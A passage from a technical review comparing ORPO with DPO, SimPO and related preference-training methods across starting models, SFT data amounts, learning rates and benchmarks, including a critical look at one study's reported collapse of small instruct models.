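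The pattern was weaker on other tasks. With the 3B model, pairwise and pointwise methods had similar scores on instructions and on summaries, where APO-Zero, a pointwise method, came first with 92.6%. In math, the two groups had similar scores at 7B, but at 14B the four pairwise methods scored between 31.5% and 32.8%, while the pointwise methods scored about 31%.

The two groups among the eight published methods may also differ in some other design choice. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore took two further scores from the literature and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. On the 14B math model, the pairwise version did better both times, with 31.6% against 29.2% and 28.4% against 27.5%. These differences are smaller than those on AlpacaEval, but here only the form of the loss changed.

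Their explanation considers what happens when both answers' scores rise by the same amount. A pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the scores, while a pointwise loss usually changes. For ASFT, the derivative of the preference term with respect to such a shift is $P_w + P_l - 1$. In the worked example with $P_w = 0.497$ and $P_l = 0.407$, this is −0.096, so a small increase in both scores lowers the loss. With both likelihoods at 0.1, it is −0.8. Much of the ASFT update then goes toward changing the general level of the scores for that prompt, which has no bearing on which answer is better.

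Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up some of the model's limited capacity. On an easy task the model has capacity left over, and on a very hard one it does poorly with either loss, so the groups should differ most on tasks of medium difficulty. They reproduced this pattern with tiny neural networks on artificial data. It is less certain that the same mechanism operates in an 8B language model, because they labeled the tasks easy, medium and hard partly based on the results.

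The original ORPO loss combines a pairwise term with a supervised term that depends on $P_w$ alone, so raising both scores lowers the full loss. This may be why ORPO (14.8) and ASFT (14.5) scored so closely in one-stage training. The advantage of the pairwise form appeared only after Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the supervised loss.

### How much SFT is enough

To test how much data a separate SFT stage needs, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 training dialogues, then applied each preference method with its best settings. With 5% to 10% of the dialogues, the methods reached at least 95% of the scores they reached with the full set.

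That is roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues. If an SFT example is about as long as a preference example, SFT on 10% of UltraChat adds only 17% to the compute of one epoch of training with the odds-ratio term on UltraFeedback. Skipping SFT, ORPO's main practical advantage, therefore saves little compute when the SFT stage can be this short, though it still saves the work of setting up and checking a second run.

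When SFT used only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO, which have a reference model, did better than the other methods. At 3%, even ASFT did better than the odds-ratio term. A developer with only a few thousand example dialogues might therefore be better off with DPO than with the two-stage version of ORPO.

### The case for training jointly

Training in sequence also risks forgetting, because nothing in the second stage's loss directly preserves what the model learned in the first. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified language model, measuring success by a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses. It proves that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves this sum a fixed distance above its minimum, however long each stage lasts. If training instead alternates at random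 between the two losses, the distance shrinks toward zero.

They then trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using GPT-4-generated instruction data for SFT and a version of HH-RLHF for DPO. The table gives win rates in percent against answers from the HH-RLHF test set, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Share of DPO in training | One after the other | Weighted sum of both losses | Alternating at random |
|---|---|---|---|
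| 25% | 57.2 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 65.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| 75% | 59.4 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

Joint training outperformed two-stage training by about 19 to 31 points. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the differences were at most three points, and joint training was not always better. The weighted sum took up to 58% longer to run, while alternating added little time.

These results seem to be the reverse of those for ORPO, but the experiments differ in two ways. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the opposite of the usual order, and a model that finishes with SFT would be expected to lose some of its preference training. The two stages also used different data. In the main test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, both stages used the same chosen answers, so preference training was less likely to make the model forget its SFT data. Fernando and colleagues consider it a limitation that ORPO does not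 allow separate datasets for the two tasks.

A second argument is about how training combines evidence from examples and preferences. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and that A makes up 60 of 100 example answers and wins 9 of 10 comparisons. Joint training pools the counts, so the model chooses A with a probability of 69/110, or 63%. Training in sequence multiplies the odds of 1.5 from the examples by the odds of 9 from the comparisons, which gives odds of 13.5, or a probability of 93%. The ten comparisons then outweigh the hundred examples, and a few wrong labels among them could change the result a great deal.

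The pooled estimate is steadier, but it is better only for reproducing how often people give each answer. In most cases, a chat assistant should give the better answer nearly every time. If people really prefer A nine times out of ten, 93% may be closer to what a developer wants than 63%.

Li and colleagues also tested joint training on a Mistral 7B model, with UltraChat as examples and UltraFeedback as preferences. The variant most like ORPO, which adds an NLL loss to the DPO loss, beat Zephyr-β on a set of six benchmarks. Zephyr-β was trained on the same two datasets in sequence. But the joint runs started from a model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, so they support keeping a supervised loss during preference training but don't support skipping the SFT stage.

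The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. The six benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and math, so scores fall when a model forgets what it learned earlier. DPO can cause such losses, and in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) it lowered the average score of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven similar benchmarks by 2.8 points. Forgetting doesn't always occur, however, and in Li's experiments with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no method changed the average on three general benchmarks by more than 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, scores depend on which answers a judge prefers, and a supervised loss can keep a model from changing enough to produce those answers.

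One-stage ORPO gets little of the protection that joint training can offer, because its supervised loss covers only the chosen answers and no other instruction data. A developer could mix SFT batches from UltraChat into an ORPO run, much as Fernando and colleagues alternate between SFT and DPO. Training would still take one stage, and not every example would need a rejected answer, but none of these experiments tested this.

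## How the starting model changes the result

A score for ORPO can come from quite different experiments, depending on the model at the start of training:

- A base model cannot hold a conversation yet. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO for this case, in which the supervised loss teaches the model to answer at all.
- A model after SFT already answers in the right format, because a developer has trained it on example dialogues such as UltraChat.
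- A finished instruct model, such as Llama 3 Instruct, has gone through its maker's own SFT and usually preference training too, mostly on unpublished data.

A base model needs ORPO's supervised loss, but the same loss usually trains an instruct model further on answers it didn't write, which may be worse than its own.

### Four settings from 2024

Meng and colleagues covered all three starting points in the comparison they published with SimPO. Their models are now old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. In the two "Base" settings, they ran SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started with finished models and had each one answer every UltraFeedback prompt five times. A ranking model called PairRM scored the answers, and the best and worst became the pair used to train that model.

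Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and then the win rate on Arena-Hard, in percent.

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
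| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

The ORPO model in the first row seems not to have started from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods, although a footnote in the paper says that ORPO always did. Meng and colleagues published a list of models with their code, and it lists the ORPO model for this setting as Mistral-ORPO-β, which KAIST AI had trained in one stage from the base model. KAIST AI had also reported the same win rates for Mistral-ORPO-β as those in the first row, 14.7% with length control and 12.2% without.

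The Mistral Base row therefore compares one-stage with two-stage training. ORPO and DPO are practically tied on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO is ahead on Arena-Hard, where the 95% confidence intervals (5.9 to 7.9 for ORPO, 9.4 to 11.7 for DPO) do not overlap. The data also differed, much as in the original comparison with Zephyr-β.

Meng and colleagues trained the other three ORPO models themselves, for one epoch with 128 pairs per batch. They searched four learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ and four values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2.0. They report these ranges but not the values they selected. The search was fair for models that had already been through SFT.

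According to the same footnote, ORPO did better from SFT checkpoints than from base models. This may depend on the learning rates. The highest rate in the search is an eighth of the one Hong and colleagues used, and is probably too low to teach a base model the chat format in one epoch. Starting from an SFT checkpoint also adds the UltraChat data to the model's training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no benefit from running SFT before training with the full ORPO loss. They allowed learning rates of up to $10^{-5}$ for one-stage ORPO and used the same answers in both stages.

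In the Llama 3 Base setting, ORPO nearly doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval score but stayed 6 points below DPO. Results differed between the two Instruct settings. On Mistral Instruct, ORPO came close to DPO on AlpacaEval and beat it by 4.5 points on Arena-Hard, with answers of about the same length. On Llama 3 Instruct, ORPO gained only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.3 for DPO. Both Instruct settings used the same prompts, loss and method of making pairs, so knowing that the starting model is an instruct model isn't enough to predict how well ORPO will do.

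Label quality also mattered a lot. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model on Llama 3 Instruct, ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 38.1%, and DPO's rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. ORPO uses the chosen answer twice, once in the comparison and once as text to imitate, so one would expect it to be sensitive to which answer the labeler picks.

### Math and instruction following

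Llama 3 8B Instruct lost less of its math ability with ORPO than with DPO or SimPO. Before preference training, it solved 68.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. With the original labels, it solved 64.6% after ORPO, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. Meng and colleagues suspect that ORPO's supervised loss explains the difference.

They also tested this more directly by adding a supervised loss to SimPO, using the better labels:

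| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO with a supervised loss | 41.4 | 64.1 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 66.7 |

Adding the supervised loss to SimPO brings its scores close to ORPO's on both tests. The model recovers most of the math performance it had lost, but its AlpacaEval score falls by 12.3 points. This is probably the best evidence on what the supervised loss does to a finished model. The loss limits how much training changes the model, which preserves what it already did well but also holds back changes it still needed. The model wrote the chosen answers itself, so imitating a weaker model cannot explain the lower AlpacaEval score.

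*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) evaluates the same four settings on six other tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. The table gives the average score over all six, and the IFEval score separately.

| Setting | Average: before / DPO / ORPO | IFEval: before / DPO / ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 25.4 / 26.8 / 31.6 | 3.4 / 11.1 / 28.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 31.9 / 33.9 / 34.5 | 29.0 / 34.3 / 40.0 |
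| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 34.9 / 34.2 / 32.6 | 48.4 / 49.0 / 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 38.6 / 38.2 / 37.3 | 50.7 / 48.9 / 43.0 |

ORPO raised the average score in both Base settings and lowered it in both Instruct settings. Nearly all of the loss came from IFEval, while scores on the other five tests barely changed.

The large gain on Mistral Base is doubtful. An IFEval score of 3.4% is implausibly low for a chat model. Hong and colleagues quote 42.33% for Zephyr-β, which was trained in much the same way as the DPO model in this row. A mismatch in the chat format could explain such low scores. Also, if the survey used the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues list, the ORPO model in this row is Mistral-ORPO-β, which never went through the SFT stage.

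The drop on the Instruct models is more credible, because their starting scores look normal. The evidence that the supervised loss caused it is mixed. On Mistral Instruct, the three methods with the lowest IFEval scores, ORPO, CPO and SLiC-HF, all include a supervised loss. But on Llama 3 Instruct, CPO's score did not drop, while KTO, which has no supervised loss, dropped as much as ORPO.

### A collapse on two small instruct models

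Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, report far worse results. In June 2026 they published a comparison of six preference methods on three small instruct models, trained on UltraFeedback with LoRA adapters. Unlike Meng and colleagues, they used the answers that came with the dataset. GPT-5.4-mini graded the models on MT-Bench:

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
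|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |

Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, a drop far too large to be chance, even on this benchmark. Its score fell in every category, including from 8.25 to 2.75 in math and from 5.70 to 1.30 in the humanities. SmolLM3 did about as well with ORPO as with DPO.

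The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for ORPO, ten times the rate for DPO and SimPO. All three methods trained for one epoch with an effective batch of 32 pairs. The size of an AdamW step depends mostly on the learning rate and little on the size of the gradient, so ORPO could change the adapter weights roughly ten times as much. Sinha and colleagues report no search over learning rates and no run with SFT alone at the higher rate, so their results cannot separate the effect of the ORPO objective from that of its training settings.

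The settings are not obviously extreme, though. Hong and colleagues trained all the parameters of a base Mistral 7B with a higher learning rate, the same $\lambda$ of 0.1 and similar data, and got a good chat model. LoRA usually tolerates higher learning rates than full-parameter training does. The Chinese-Chat models, which also started from Llama 3 Instruct, had all their parameters trained at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, with no reported collapse.

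With $\lambda = 0.1$, the run was mostly ordinary SFT, as the gradient weights in the earlier worked example show. One epoch of light SFT on reasonable answers should not leave a model nearly unable to answer, so a score of 2.12 looks more like a fault in the output, such as a wrong chat format or answers that never stop. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per sequence. It cuts off long answers, and a supervised loss would train the model to imitate these unfinished answers. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why SmolLM3 didn't have the same problem. Reading some of Llama's answers would probably settle the question.

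### What changed inside the models

Sinha and colleagues also looked for traces of the damage in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations for the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback pairs. Then they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the chosen answer from the difference between the two sets of activations. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, in percent.

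| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84.4 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 89.0 | 84.7 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |

ORPO made the chosen and rejected answers harder for a probe to tell apart in Llama and Qwen3. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy by a similar amount, but the DPO models did not get worse on MT-Bench, so the loss in probe accuracy cannot explain the collapse.

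They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the feature with the highest average activation in each original model and measured it again after training. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3, the same split as on MT-Bench. They also used a crosscoder, which learns features for the original and trained models together. The results suggested that ORPO weakens many features the two models share, while DPO tends to change their direction.

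These measurements warrant some caution. The tracked features are numbered 15132 and 6910, although the stated size of the feature set is 4,096. Sinha and colleagues also report a 400% drop in Qwen3's median activation, but a positive quantity cannot fall by more than 100%. The crosscoder for Llama after ORPO explains only 69% of the variance in the original model's activations, below their 75% minimum. They acknowledge that the analysis is diagnostic and does not establish causes. It is consistent with ORPO having changed the Llama and Qwen3 models a lot, which was already clear from the MT-Bench scores.

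### A pull toward the dataset's answers

One candidate explanation for damage to instruct models lies in the supervised loss itself. Let $q$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt $x$ in the training data, and $\pi_\theta$ the distribution of the model's own answers. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

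The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the dataset's, and is zero only when the two are the same. The loss can therefore fall only if the model's answers become more like the dataset's, whether or not the dataset's answers are better. ORPO averages the loss over tokens, which changes how much long and short answers count, but minimizing it still makes the model's answers more like the dataset's.

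The odds-ratio term does not correct for this. It compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, and neither has to resemble what the model would have written. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can still be mediocre.

The harm from the pull depends on the starting model. A base model can gain a lot from it. For an instruct model trained on UltraFeedback, the target is the highest-rated of four answers, all written by models from 2023 or earlier, and the pool of models included some weak ones. Qwen3 4B Instruct probably writes better answers than many of those. If the model writes its own training answers, $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ are nearly the same at first, so choosing the best of five moves the target only a little, mostly toward better answers.

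This mechanism could explain a moderate decline like Qwen3's but hardly one like Llama's, because a model that imitated UltraFeedback perfectly would still be a decent assistant. Mistral-ORPO-α learned from little besides UltraFeedback and scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, though the judge may have been more lenient.

### Successful runs, and what they had in common

ORPO has improved instruct models when the training answers suited them and the learning rate was low. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five solutions to each math problem, and each training pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one. The model's GSM8K score was 76.1% before training. With the learning rate from the original ORPO paper, $8 \times 10^{-6}$, the score fell to 45.6%. At $7 \times 10^{-7}$ it reached 76.9%, and the best ORPO run, at $5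 \times 10^{-7}$, reached 79.0%.

That best score is somewhat inflated, because it is the highest across several settings and five epochs on a test with a standard error of about one point. The fall to 45.6% is far too large to be explained by selection or noise. It shows that a learning rate suited to a base model can badly damage an instruct model, even one trained on its own answers.

The same experiments also suggest that the supervised loss did not cause that fall. SFT alone on the correct solutions used even higher learning rates, $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and still reached 76.7%. Its average over the five epochs never dropped below 73.7%. The ORPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, ten times the value in Sinha and colleagues' runs, so the odds-ratio term is the more likely cause. At low learning rates, ORPO was fairly steady. Its average over the epochs stayed above 76% on all four kinds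 of training data, while SimPO's fell below 60% on two of them.

Answers from stronger models can help as well. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to explain school science questions. The training pairs came from two other models, one of them a much better tutor. GPT-4o, playing the student, rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

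| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| SimPO | 2.98 |
| DPO | 3.08 |
| SFT | 3.19 |
| ORPO | 3.35 |

SFT alone achieved about 90% of ORPO's gain, so most of the improvement came from imitating better explanations. In this case, the pull toward the dataset helped the model. All methods ran with default settings, so their ranking is less certain. It is also unclear whether training started from the base or the instruct version of Qwen2-VL-2B.

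*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), a study on updating facts across languages, applied ORPO after SFT on the same task. The average score rose from 83.41 to 86.41 with ORPO and fell to 83.26 with DPO, which the study attributes to DPO's lack of a supervised loss. As in math, the chosen answers were correct, not just preferred, so they were safer to imitate.

None of these studies varied the source of the answers while keeping the model, the learning rate and $\lambda$ fixed. The successful runs differ from those of Sinha and colleagues in several of these factors at once. Two more runs on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct would help explain the collapse: ORPO at DPO's learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and plain SFT on the chosen answers at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. If the SFT run also collapsed, the odds ratio would have contributed little to ORPO's collapse.
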